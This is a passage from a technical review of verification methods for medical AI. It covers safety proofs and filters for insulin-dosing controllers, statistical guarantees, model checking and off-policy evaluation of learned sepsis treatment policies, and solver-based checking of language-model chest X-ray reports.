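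- S, p₂, p₃ and n lie within known ranges.
- Food adds glucose at no more than a known rate, and D is never negative.
- The errors in the controller's estimates of X and I stay within known bounds.
- Glucose starts inside the range, and X and I start close to their targets.
- Six inequalities hold for the worst values in all these ranges.

Glucose can leave the safe range only by reaching 70 or 180 while still moving outward. At 180, one inequality ensures that the insulin effect is stronger than the effect of the largest meal, so glucose must be falling. At 70, another ensures that the drift back to the resting level is stronger than any leftover insulin effect, so glucose must be rising. X and I can rise only as fast as the pump allows and fall only as fast as the body clears insulin, and the other four inequalities ensure that they can still follow their targets.

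These inequalities are hard to satisfy. With the paper's average value of S, 0.028 per minute, and a resting level of 80 mg/dL, glucose at 70 mg/dL drifts up by 0.028 × 10 = 0.28 mg/dL per minute. A leftover effect X lowers glucose by 70X per minute, so X must stay below 0.004. X fades by 2.5% per minute, which is at most 0.0001 per minute when X is below 0.004. One of the inequalities then implies that the controller's target for X must never change faster than 0.0001 per minute.

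In the paper's simulation, a 70 g lunch raised glucose to about 167 mg/dL, which is 87 above the resting level. (Elsewhere the paper gives the peak as 156 or 170.) Glucose at its peak is neither rising nor falling, so the food must have been adding at least 0.028 × 87 ≈ 2.4 mg/dL per minute. To outweigh this at 180 mg/dL, κ must be more than 2.4/180, or about 0.013. A target that moves by at most 0.0001 per minute would need over two hours to get from zero to κ, so glucose would have to take at least that long to go from 125 to 180 mg/dL. After an ordinary meal, it often rises faster. The paper doesn't give the controller's settings or the bound on meals, so a reader can't check whether the simulated controller satisfies the theorem's conditions, but these figures make it doubtful.

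### How the controller did in simulation

Singh and colleagues simulated 72 hours with ten unannounced meals of 25 to 70 g and compared their controller with four others. The PID controller, which had an added safety layer, sets the dose from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Sliding-mode control pushes the system toward a chosen path and keeps it there. The two versions of model predictive control (MPC) simulate the patient's near future and choose the dose with the best predicted result. The second patient in the table responds three times as strongly to insulin as the controllers' patient models do.

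| Controller | Time in range, average patient | Highest glucose, average patient (mg/dL) | Time in range, sensitive patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glycemic Safety Tube | 100% | 170 | 100% |
| PID with safety layer | 96.9% | 193 | 98.5% |
| Sliding mode | 96.3% | 192 | 64.1% |
| Linear MPC | 100% | 177 | 100% |
| Nonlinear MPC | 96.5% | 198 | 96.7% |

Sliding mode was the only controller that caused low glucose, and under it the sensitive patient spent 35% of the time below 70 mg/dL. Linear MPC kept both patients in range without a theorem guaranteeing that it would, though it took several hundred times as much computing time per dose. The new controller also kept glucose in range in 300 further runs that varied S, p₂ and p₃ by up to 30%, resting levels by up to 10%, and mealtimes by up to an hour.

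The team then tested the controller on a simulator with 13 state variables instead of three. With three meals a day, all six virtual patients spent between 1% and 10% of the time above 180 mg/dL. Three of them also exceeded 180 without eating. None went below 70. The theorem's upper limit therefore did not hold in the larger model, but its lower limit did, at least for these six patients. The upper limit probably failed because insulin goes straight into the blood in the three-equation model, whereas a real pump puts it under the skin, where it takes time to absorb. Singh and colleagues leave that delay, and the delay in the sensor, to future work.

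### A filter that can switch off the pump

Like the rule layer around a clinical agent, a safety filter checks each dose that another controller proposes. The other controller can therefore be an unverified neural network. This design goes back to the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verified controller takes over when a more capable but unverified one is about to act dangerously. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adapts it to networks that keep learning. In the paper's insulin example, the simple controller turns the pump off. A patient's state is called recoverable if glucose would never fall below 4 mmol/L (72 mg/dL) with the pump left off.

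1. The network proposes a dose.
2. The filter simulates one time step with that dose, and then simulates the patient with the pump off until glucose stops falling.
3. If the lowest value is below 4 mmol/L, the filter rejects the dose and turns the pump off.
4. While the pump is off, the network continues to propose doses, which the software only simulates. It scores each result, with the heaviest penalties for low glucose, and uses the scores to retrain the network.
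5. The filter also simulates the next ten steps with the network in charge. If it would not have to reject any of the doses, it hands back control.

Suppose glucose is 6 mmol/L, which is normal, but insulin already under the skin will lower it to 4.5. The filter would reject a new dose that lowered this minimum by another 0.7, to 3.8, even though glucose would stay normal for some time.

The guarantee follows by induction, as it did for vancomycin. If the patient starts in a recoverable state, the filter passes only doses that lead to another recoverable state. If it rejects a dose, turning off the pump keeps the state recoverable by definition.

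Phan and colleagues deliberately used a poorly trained network. In 10,000 simulated runs, the filter had to intervene in 250 of the first 400 and in none of the rest. Without the filter, the network reached an unrecoverable state from all 1,000 tested starting states before retraining and from none afterward. These tests don't prove that the retrained network is safe, so it still needs the filter.

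However, the conditions were easy because the simulated patient ate nothing and followed the filter's equations exactly, and the filter received the true amount of insulin under the skin and in the blood. The guarantee also does not cover high glucose, so a controller that never turned the pump on would satisfy it.

### GlucOS: a filter that a person has lived with

GlucOS is a complete insulin delivery system that runs on an iPhone. Its neural network predicts meals and can dose ahead of them, while a simple PID controller responds only to what the sensor and pump have already recorded. Venugopalan and colleagues reason that all correct dosing methods give about the same total insulin over a long enough period and differ only in timing. A filter therefore compares the network's doses over the past three hours with the controller's. It cuts the network's doses if their total exceeds the controller's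 by more than three hours' worth of background insulin, the amount a person needs without eating.

For someone who needs one unit an hour, this allows up to three extra units. If each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL and the person doesn't eat the predicted meal, the extra insulin would eventually lower glucose by 150 mg/dL. The system can offset this only by withholding background insulin while the body continues to release glucose. Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge that low glucose could result. Their filter limits the size of an overdose, while the filter in the Neural Simplex study rules out low glucose, but only within a much simpler model.

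The team used proof for only some parts of the system.

| Part of GlucOS | Assurance |
|---|---|
| Key functions that calculate and limit doses | Proof |
| The network's doses | Limit at run time |
| Pump driver, about 14,500 lines of code | Check at run time that each message matches the command |
| The patient's response to insulin | Check at run time against the expected change in glucose |
| Sensor driver and hardware, pump hardware, phone operating system | Assumed to work |

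For the proofs, the team rewrote the functions in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each function has a condition that must hold before it runs and another that must hold afterward, and the verifier checks that if the first holds, the second will too. This work exposed nine bugs, all outside the core dosing algorithms, in less prominent code such as user settings that interacted with the algorithms in ways the team had missed. Dafny can't produce code in Swift, the app's language, so the team translated the corrected functions back by hand, line by line, and tested the Swift version, which was not itself formally verified.

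To test the limit, the team made the network multiply its doses by ten in 21 simulated patients. Without the limit, every patient's glucose was below 70 mg/dL the entire time. With it, glucose was in range 78% of the time on average, compared with 88% for the normal network. The text doesn't include how much of the other 22% was low glucose, the main danger in an attack of this kind.

Seven people used GlucOS, but only one let it control his insulin. The other six, all students, used only its low-glucose warnings for two months. Their time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.7% to 1.6%, but there was no control group. The man who used the whole system started with the simple controller alone and was in range 96.3% of the time. In the one week reported with the network, he was in range 97.2% of the time and had no low glucose. The filter overrode the network 27% of the time that week. These results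 are encouraging, but one week of data from one person is too little to show that the system prevents rare and dangerous lows.

### What a 95% guarantee means

Some researchers treat the simulator as a black box and make a statistical claim about its results. In *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020), Fan, Qin and colleagues draw random sets of meals, simulate a day for each set, and record the margin by which glucose stays under an upper limit. They use half the days to fit a formula that predicts the margin from the meals, and the other half to measure the formula's errors.

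Suppose there are 19 days in the second half and the largest error is 12 mg/dL. A new day drawn in the same way gives a twentieth error. Any of the 20 is equally likely to be the largest, so the new one exceeds 12 with a probability of at most 1 in 20. In other words, the true margin is within 12 mg/dL of the prediction with a probability of at least 95%. This is a conformal bound. With m errors, one takes the k-th smallest, where

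k = ⌈0.95 × (m + 1)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. If the smallest margin the formula predicts for any meals in a region is larger than the bound, Fan and colleagues call the whole region safe with 95% confidence.

The formula doesn't have to be accurate, because larger errors only widen the bound. The method also doesn't require analyzing the equations, so it can handle simulators too complex for the proofs above. But unlike a proof, it allows exceptions. If glucose stays within the limit on 95% of days, it may exceed the limit by any amount on the other 18 or so days a year.

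The 95% is also an average over all kinds of day. Suppose nine days in ten are ordinary and have a 1% chance of failure, while one in ten has a large late dinner and a 40% chance. The overall failure rate is 4.9%, which is within the 5% limit, but someone who often eats large late dinners gets little protection. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) makes the same objection about treatments, because a risky one can look acceptable when safer decisions for other patients bring the average down. The 95% also averages over the random choice of calibration days, as *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) explains, so an unlucky set of days can give a bound that holds less than 95% of the time.

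Fan and colleagues tested their method on one simulated adolescent, and only for high glucose. With five meals a day, the method classed the entire region as safe, but direct sampling found that 6.6% of it was unsafe. The small number of simulations may explain the discrepancy. They report using ten per region. Even if all ten were used to measure errors, a 95% bound would require the kth-smallest error with k = ⌈0.95 × 11⌉ = 11, and there would be only ten errors. If half were used, the largest of the five errors would support a guarantee of only 5/6, or 83%. A 95% bound requires at least 19 errors.

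*Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (Shmarov, Bartocci and colleagues, 2019) combines proof and sampling to search for PID settings, using a glucose model with nine state variables, three meals of random size and timing, and a noisy sensor. Sampling handles the randomness, and an SMT-based solver ensures that numerical errors in solving the equations cannot affect the result. The goal was for glucose to stay between 4 and 16 mmol/L (72 to 288 mg/dL) for 24 hours and end close to its target, with a probability of at least 95%. For the best controller, the 99% confidence interval for that probability ran from 94.2% to 99.2%, which did not confirm that it met the goal. The upper limit of 16 mmol/L is also far looser than the clinical range.

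### Meals, sensors, exercise and real patients

An unannounced meal mainly risks pushing glucose above the upper limit. The Glycemic Safety Tube allows for such a meal if its glucose is absorbed slowly enough. Phan and colleagues left meals out of their model, but this should not weaken their guarantee against low glucose, because food would only raise glucose. For GlucOS, the greater danger is that the network doses insulin for a meal the patient does not eat. The statistical methods cover unannounced meals that resemble the simulated ones, so they may not cover an unusually large one.

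The Glycemic Safety Tube's inequalities allow for errors in the estimates of X and I but not in glucose, which the control law treats as exact. Near 70 mg/dL this hardly matters, since the reading would have to be 55 mg/dL too high before the controller commanded any extra insulin effect. Near 180 mg/dL, a reading that is too low would make the controller command less insulin effect than the proof requires. The bounds on X and I are also weaker than the theorem needs. They come from an estimator that assumes an average patient who isn't eating, and they cover only three standard deviations, so larger errors are possible. GlucOS handles sensor error more carefully. Its Dafny code includes a variable for the patient's actual glucose, used only in the proof, which holds as long as the sensor stays within the manufacturer's stated error.

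Exercise is harder to handle because it lowers glucose without any insulin. In the Bergman model this would make D negative, which violates an assumption of the theorem. At 70 mg/dL, the proof relies on glucose drifting back toward its resting level at 0.28 mg/dL per minute, or about 17 per hour, and exercise can easily lower it faster than that. The Neural Simplex filter would underestimate how far glucose would fall and could pass a dose it should reject. A statistical guarantee wouldn't cover exercise unless the simulated days included it, and Fan and colleagues varied only meals.

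GlucOS can at least detect the problem. It stops insulin if glucose is falling at least 30 mg/dL per hour faster than GlucOS calculates, and hands control to the user if this lasts more than two hours. Venugopalan and colleagues call this check a "biological invariant," but the patient's body can violate it, unlike an invariant in the sense used for vancomycin. Over 90 days, the man who used the system violated it 9% of the time, for at most 65 minutes at a stretch. In the week that the team reviewed with him, exercise caused all five episodes of half an hour or more. By the time GlucOS stops insulin, some is already in the body, so the patient may still need to eat.

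That 9% is also the only measurement in these studies of how often a real person departs from the model. Singh and colleagues used the 13-variable simulator, an open-source version of an FDA-approved one, and the GlucOS and conformal studies used the same software. Any mistake in the software would affect all three studies, so good results in all of them are weaker evidence than they would be from separate simulators.

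None of these studies identifies an approved commercial system that relies on a proof of this kind. Venugopalan and colleagues state that no other open-source system used formal methods at the time, but make no such claim about commercial systems. Manufacturers may verify parts of their software without publishing the results, so it is unclear whether any approved product relies on a formal proof.

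## A learned policy for treating sepsis

The insulin studies started from equations for how the body handles glucose. Sepsis affects too many organs for a short set of equations to describe it well, so researchers have tried to learn its likely course and the best treatment from hospital records. Most of this work concerns intravenous fluids, which add volume to the blood, and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too much of either can harm the patient, and doctors still disagree about how much to give and when.

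### From hospital records to a decision process

The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) modelled the patient as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action. The patient's earlier history affects these probabilities only if the state records it.

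The team used up to 72 hours of data from each of 17,083 intensive care admissions in MIMIC-III, a US database, and divided the data into four-hour blocks. Each block had 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and a clustering algorithm sorted similar blocks into 750 states. Fluids and vasopressors each had five dose levels, including zero, so there were 25 possible actions.

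The transition probabilities come from counting. Let C(s, a) be the number of times doctors chose action a in state s, and C(s, a, s′) the number of those times that the patient was in state s′ four hours later. Then

p(s, a, s′) = C(s, a, s′) / C(s, a)

If doctors gave a certain combination 50 times in one state, and 10 of those patients moved to state 12 next, the estimated probability of that move is 0.2.

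Survival for 90 days earned a reward of 100, and death earned a penalty of 100. An algorithm called policy iteration calculated the value of a policy, switched to any action that did better, and repeated this until nothing improved. The resulting policy gave less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had. The team estimated its value at 84.5 on records from 128 other hospitals, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Ignoring a small discount on later rewards, these values correspond to survival rates of about 92% and 78%. Very few treatments in intensive care save that many lives, so the size of the gain is a reason to examine how the team estimated it.

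### The dispute over the AI Clinician

No patient had received the AI Clinician's treatment, so the team estimated its value from patients whom doctors had treated in their own way. This is called off-policy evaluation. The version they used gives each patient a weight:

w = product over all decisions of (probability that the new policy picks the recorded action) / (probability that doctors pick it)

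The estimate is a weighted average of the patients' outcomes. It gives large weights to patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends, and almost no weight to patients who were treated differently.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noted in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that in most of the original paper's 500 models, a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than the doctors. They took this odd result as a sign that the evaluation favored policies that avoid the sickest patients.

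Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the no-drug policy's score came only from the healthiest patients, who received no drugs. They argued that the same bias could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician gives more vasopressor than doctors do. Their reply shows that the policy had not simply learned to do nothing, but they concede that the method can rank a plainly bad policy above doctors. A milder form of the bias could still affect a policy that does treat people.

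Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour blocks. Vasopressors act almost at once, so a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover under treatment within one block, and the summary may then show normal pressure together with a vasopressor. An algorithm could learn from this that patients with normal pressure need the drug. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours is coarse. They had a stronger case for rejecting an example in which the policy left one patient's low blood pressure untreated for hours, because Jeter and colleagues had produced the example with their own model, trained on different patients.

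The number of patients behind such estimates is often tiny. Suppose a policy and the doctors agree on half of all decisions. A record with 13 decisions then matches throughout with a probability of 1 in 2¹³, or 1 in 8,192. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

If one of ten patients has a weight of 10 and the others each have a weight of 1, the effective sample is 19²/109, or about 3.3. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), who include three of the AI Clinician's creators, report in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that the effective sample for one sepsis policy was only a few dozen out of 3,855 patients. They conclude that learning from records is most reliable for refining what doctors already do, because a policy close to current practice has a larger effective sample.

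Komorowski and colleagues describe their system as "nowhere near ready as a medical device" and call for prospective testing.

### ICU-Sepsis and rare treatments

Later groups rebuilt the sepsis model with small differences, which made their results hard to compare. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) provides a standard version for testing learning algorithms. This version has 716 states, follows the AI Clinician's method, and uses data from about 17,000 patients in the same database.

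ICU-Sepsis differs from the AI Clinician mainly in how it handles rare treatments. The AI Clinician accepted a treatment in a given state if it occurred more than five times there, while ICU-Sepsis requires more than 20 occurrences. If an algorithm picks a rarer treatment, ICU-Sepsis substitutes the average result of the accepted ones.

| Policy | Survival in ICU-Sepsis | Survival with the threshold at 5 |
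|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 78% | 74% |
| Doctors, as estimated from the records | 78% | 77% |
| Best possible | 88% | 96% |

Choudhary and colleagues call the 96% unreasonably high and suspect that the optimal policy exploits rare treatments that happened to turn out well. This can easily happen when each treatment has few recorded cases. Suppose ten treatments for a state all have a true survival rate of 80%, and the records contain six cases of each. The chance that at least one treatment has six survivors out of six is 95%. An algorithm that picks the treatment with the highest recorded survival rate would then choose it and estimate its survival rate at 100%. With 21 cases of each, the chance that at least one treatment has no recorded deaths falls to 9%.

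Raising the threshold reduces this kind of error but doesn't remove it. In the model, random treatment choices also score as well as the doctors' choices. Choudhary and colleagues say this is because only common, reasonable treatments remain to choose from. That seems right, but it also means the model contains no information about the effects of unusual, dangerous doses.

### Checking every policy at once

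Gross applied probabilistic model checking to ICU-Sepsis in February 2026 with COOL-MC, a tool that works on top of an existing model checker called Storm. The toy patient in the first section, who could pass through an intermediate state before surviving or dying, shows how a model checker finds the best policy. Write x for the best achievable chance of survival from each state. Then x is 1 for survival and 0 for death, and

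x(intermediate) = 0.8

x(start) = max(0.3 + 0.7 × x(intermediate), 0.4 × x(intermediate)) = max(0.86, 0.32) = 0.86

Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the worst policy. Setting x(intermediate) to 0 gives the best chance of surviving without entering the intermediate state, which is 0.3.

Real patients can recover and relapse, which makes the equations depend on each other. Suppose that from the intermediate state 70% survive, 20% die and 10% return to the start. Then x(intermediate) = 0.7 + 0.1 × x(start), and solving this together with x(start) = 0.3 + 0.7 × x(intermediate) gives about 0.85. The sepsis model needs one such equation for each of 717 states. (The extra state is a starting point from which patients enter according to their condition on admission.)

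The results cover every policy that the model allows.

| Outcome in the model | Lowest under any policy | Highest under any policy |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 63.3% | 87.51% |
| Survival without ever having severe organ dysfunction | 29.9% | 46.7% |
| Severe organ dysfunction together with high lactate | 20.5% | 41.5% |

These bounds are more useful than a test of a few policies, because no policy in this model can have a survival rate above 87.51%. The lower bound, 63.3%, is less informative. Even the worst policy is limited to treatments that doctors gave more than 20 times in a given state, so 63.3% isn't the survival rate under the most harmful treatment possible.

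The clinical labels also need careful interpretation. Gross counts organ dysfunction as severe if SOFA, a standard severity score, is in the top quarter, and blood pressure as low if it is in the bottom quarter. Under any policy, at least 52.7% of patients reach a low-pressure state. But that figure includes patients who are already in such a state on admission, and a different cutoff would change it even if the patients were the same. Gross also labels a state with both a high score and low pressure "septic shock", and finds that at least 18.7% of patients reach one. Jeter and colleagues give the medical definition, which requires low pressure despite fluids, a need for vasopressors and high lactate. The computed probability is therefore correct for Gross's label but not for septic shock as doctors define it.

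Storm can solve this model because clustering has made it small. Each cluster has 47 features, and even if every feature took only two values, there would be 2⁴⁷, or about 140 trillion, possible states. This is the state explosion problem mentioned earlier. Gross found that writing the features into the model as separate variables produced files of several gigabytes, which used up the available memory before Storm could load them. Numbering the states and keeping the features in a separate table solved the memory problem for this model.

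For larger models, COOL-MC builds only the part that a particular policy can reach. A fixed policy selects one action in each state, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain, which has probabilities but no choices. In the sepsis study, this reduced the number of transitions from 112,821 to 35,045, but all 717 states remained reachable.

### A policy copied from the answer

Gross also trained a neural network to choose treatments. Storm computed that patients treated according to its choices survive with probability 0.8751, which is the highest possible. This is unsurprising given how the network was trained.

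1. Storm computed an optimal action for every state.
2. The network learned to reproduce these actions from the 47 features, a method called behavioral cloning.
3. The network then treated simulated patients in 25,000 episodes and adjusted its choices according to the results. A shield checked each action, and if the action was not optimal, the shield replaced it with one that was.

The network therefore started as a copy of the answer and was never trained on the results of worse choices. It also had four layers of 512 units, or roughly 800,000 weights, which is more than a thousand for each state it had to learn. When Choudhary and colleagues trained the same kind of algorithm from scratch, it reached 86%, and a simpler algorithm reached only 79%.

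The check was still useful, because copying can introduce errors and Storm would have exposed any that lowered survival. But the procedure requires knowing the optimal policy in advance, so it would not work for models too large to solve, which are the ones where COOL-MC is meant to be most useful. Gross suggests training on a smaller model and verifying the policy on the larger one. That result would be more informative, because the network could fail on the larger model.

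This shield also differs from the filters that limit insulin doses during treatment because it operated only during training and enforced optimality rather than a separate safety requirement.

In ICU-Sepsis, if only one treatment passed the threshold in a state, the model gives all 25 actions the results of that treatment. A policy could therefore be optimal and still recommend the maximum dose of both drugs there, though doctors hardly ever gave it, because this would not change the policy's computed survival. Anyone who wanted to use such a policy would have to remove these recommendations first, and could not tell from a survival probability of 0.8751 that they exist.

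### The dose that dominates the decisions

Gross found that in 93.4% of states, the network's most important input was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours.

Two methods showed that the fluid dose was the most important input. Feature pruning removes an input from the network by setting all the weights that lead from it to zero. Gross then rebuilt the Markov chain for the altered network and recomputed the chance of survival, which fell most when the fluid dose was removed. Permutation shuffles the values of one input among the states, leaving the network and the other 46 inputs unchanged. The more often this changes the recommended treatment, the more the input matters. This method ranks the inputs separately for each state, and the fluid dose came first in 93.4% of states.

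Gross suspects that the network learned to continue or adjust the last dose largely regardless of the patient's condition. Such a policy could work in the model and fail in a hospital where past doses and patients' conditions relate differently.

This analysis is separate from the proof. Storm computes the survival probability of a pruned network exactly, but no theorem connects that probability to whether the original network's reasoning is poor. An input can also rank first without determining nearly all the decisions. If shuffling the fluid dose changed 30% of decisions and shuffling lactate changed 29%, the fluid dose would still rank first.

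The policy's tendency to follow the previous dose might also come from the model. The full model has only about three times as many transitions as a single policy uses, so most states probably offer only a few distinct treatments. If doctors usually continue the dose they have been giving, then in a high-fluid state, most treatments common enough to be included in the model will be high-fluid ones. The best policy in the model would then follow the previous dose, and so would any faithful copy of it.

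A fault in the data could have the same effect. Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026) describes research by Shengpu Tang and colleagues on how studies of this kind line up events in time. In most papers from the past decade, including some by Tang's team, a slight misalignment lets the algorithm use later events to predict earlier ones. In simulations, policies learned from misaligned data recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. These policies did not change mortality, while policies learned from correctly aligned data lowered it by 8–10%.

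The university's account doesn't mention ICU-Sepsis, but Choudhary and colleagues deliberately kept their data processing close to the AI Clinician's, so their model may share the fault. If it does, the "previous" fluid dose could overlap with the dose the doctor was then choosing, and Gross's analysis would have picked up information about the doctor's decision in the input. A model checker can't detect this fault, because a model with this misalignment is still a valid MDP.

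### Exact answers from estimated numbers

Gross contrasts the exact probabilities from model checking with the statistical estimates used for the AI Clinician, which carry a margin of error. The contrast is fair for the calculation itself, but each transition probability in the model is also an estimate, which Storm uses as if it were exact.

Some of the error comes from clustering, which gives all patients in a state the same future even though they may differ in ways that matter. Some comes from using data from 2001–2012, because standards of care have changed since then. Modelling choices also matter. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* reports that changing the input features, the length of the time step, the reward or even the random seed can significantly change a learned sepsis policy. Choudhary and colleagues built 30 versions of their model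 with different seeds and found no important differences in its general properties. That is reassuring about the overall survival figures, but models with similar figures can still recommend different treatments for the same patient.

The hardest problem is confounding by indication, which arises when doctors choose a treatment because of something that also affects the outcome. In an example from Gottesman and colleagues, very sick patients receive fluids earlier and die more often, so a careless analyst would conclude that the early fluids caused the deaths.

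A hypothetical example shows how this affects a verified policy. Suppose the records of 200 patients put them all in the same state, but half are sicker than the records show, and the doctors can tell by examining them. Vasopressors help the sicker patients and make no difference to the others.

| Patients | Treatment | Number | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker | High dose | 80 | 48 (60%) |
| Sicker | Low dose | 20 | 10 (50%) |
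| Less sick | High dose | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Less sick | Low dose | 80 | 72 (90%) |

The model can't distinguish the two groups, so it records 66 survivors out of 100 on the high dose and 82 out of 100 on the low dose. A model checker would therefore report that the best policy is to give everyone the low dose, and that exactly 82% will survive. Only 70% would actually survive, compared with the 74% who survived under their doctors and the 75% who would survive if everyone got the high dose. More patients would die under the verified policy than under their doctors, even though the model checker's arithmetic is correct. Adding data from a million more patients would not fix the error, because the percentages would stay the same.

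Komorowski and colleagues defended their model by simulating the doctors' policy 2.5 million times. The simulated mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. But the model in the example passes the same test. If half the patients get each dose, it correctly predicts that (66% + 82%)/2 = 74% survive. A model built by counting what happened under doctors will tend to reproduce those outcomes, so a match is weak evidence about a policy that chooses different treatments.

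### Ranges in place of single probabilities

There is a standard way to handle the estimation error. In an interval MDP, each transition has a range of probabilities, and the model checker assumes the worst values within the ranges. The best policy is then the one with the highest guaranteed chance of survival:

x(s) = max over actions a of (min over allowed probabilities p of Σ p(s, a, s′) · x(s′))

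A robust MDP is the same idea with more general sets of allowed probabilities.

In the toy model, suppose the 0.8 came from 20 cases, close to the minimum that ICU-Sepsis accepts, with 16 survivors. A common formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.58 to 0.92. With the other numbers fixed, the chance of survival from the start is then between 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.58 = 0.71 and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.92 = 0.94. The original estimate of 0.86 met the requirement that at least 80% survive, but the requirement can't be proved with the interval, which seems appropriate given only 20 cases.

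For a large model, the ranges have to be wider still, because a guarantee requires every interval to contain its true value, and about 500 of 10,000 intervals at 95% confidence would not. The resulting bounds may be too loose to distinguish one treatment from another. Gross's study uses single probabilities, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 63.3% and 87.51% would remain if it used ranges instead.

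Intervals based on sample size don't account for confounding. In the example with 200 patients, more data would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Analysts can widen the interval to allow for hidden differences between patients, but they have to assume how large those differences might be because they can't determine this from the records.

Off-policy evaluation is another partial check. It can work directly from individual records, so errors in the transition probabilities affect it less, but its estimates can be imprecise. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) judged all weighting methods unreliable for sepsis. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) estimates the full spread of results under a policy, not just the average. This is more informative because two policies with the same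 average can expose patients to very different risks. Its sepsis test compared a learned policy with random doses, constant high doses and constant low doses. But the estimates still come from doctors' recorded decisions, and unrecorded reasons for those decisions can distort the spread as well as the average.

Larger databases have not solved the problem of precision. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) studied learned policies for preventing clots after a stroke. In one analysis, the effective sample was 93.6 patients out of 44,894, or 0.21%. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) nevertheless puts estimates of this kind to a new use, choosing among treatment policies based on language models.

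### What the clinical evidence adds

OVISS, a 2025 study, used records of more than 14,000 patients to examine when to start vasopressin, a second vasopressor that doctors add in septic shock. It projected that the odds of death would have been 19% lower if the learned model had guided the timing (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). *ABC'S of AI*, a commentary for clinicians, summarizes the study.

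The commentary discusses a measure called the E-value, which expresses how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain such a result away. Death is common in septic shock, so one first converts the odds ratio to an approximate risk ratio, RR = 1/√0.81 = 1.11. Then

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.11 + 0.35 = 1.46

A factor that made both the treatment and the outcome about 1.46 times as likely could therefore account for the whole benefit. How ill a patient looks to an experienced doctor could plausibly have an effect that large. Neither the confidence interval nor the exact probabilities in COOL-MC reflect this possibility.

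Randomized trials avoid the problem because doctors' impressions don't decide who gets which treatment. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reported in November that using vasopressin earlier does not lower mortality in septic shock. A model that picks a time for each patient might still do better than a general rule to start early, so the finding doesn't refute OVISS. But it makes the projected benefit look less likely if much of it was supposed to come from starting sooner.

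The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* shows how researchers can test rules of this kind. Hospitals add vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute, depending on the assigned strategy. Care teams may depart from that strategy when they think a patient needs something else. A similar trial could compare a learned policy with ordinary care.

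As with some guideline proofs, the survival probability of 87.51% assumes that doctors carry out every recommendation. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) gave critical care physicians AI advice on sepsis cases and compared their choices with a simulation in which they always agreed with it. The study separates physicians who chose a plan that the advice mentioned from those who chose a neighboring dose or something else. A model checker could account for such departures by verifying the mixture of advice and judgment that patients would receive. Someone would first have to measure, for each kind of patient, how often doctors accept the advice and what they do when they don't.

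## Language-model reports and advice checked by a solver

The methods described so far need a system with a definite structure, such as a list of rules, a small network or a few hundred patient states. A language model that writes prose lacks such a structure, so some researchers leave the model unverified and check each text it produces. A rule layer around an agent works similarly, but it checks actions, such as prescriptions, that already have a fixed format. Another program must translate prose into logic before a solver can test whether the conclusions follow from the stated facts.

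Chest X-ray reports suit this method because they describe what is visible on the image under "findings" and give the diagnoses separately under "impression". Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification*, checked reports written by vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. (This is a different team from the one behind the Glycemic Safety Tube.) Their check stops at the diagnosis. Since treatment usually depends on the diagnosis, further rules could extend the check to the choice of drug.

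1. GPT-5.2 turns clinical guidelines into draft rules, and clinicians correct them. The team did this separately for each dataset.
2. The vision-language model looks at an X-ray and writes a report.
3. A smaller language model reads the findings and marks each item on a fixed list as true or false.
4. Ordinary software searches the impression for the names of known diagnoses.
5. For every diagnosis on its list, Z3 tests whether the findings and the rules force it.

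### One X-ray and four verdicts

The costophrenic angle is the sharp corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs. Fluid around the lung, called a pleural effusion, collects there and makes the corner look blunt. A simple rule base might therefore contain

blunting → effusion

consolidation → pneumonia

where consolidation is an area of lung filled with fluid or pus instead of air. Suppose the findings mention a blunted angle and no consolidation. To test for an effusion, the software asserts the finding, the rule and the negation of the diagnosis:

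blunting ∧ (blunting → effusion) ∧ ¬effusion

This is unsatisfiable, so the effusion follows. The same test for pneumonia gives a satisfiable formula, because nothing in the findings triggers the second rule, so pneumonia does not follow. The verdict on each diagnosis then depends on whether the impression includes it.

| Diagnosis | In the impression | Not in the impression |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion (follows from the findings) | Supported | Missed |
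| Pneumonia (does not follow) | Unsupported | Correctly excluded |

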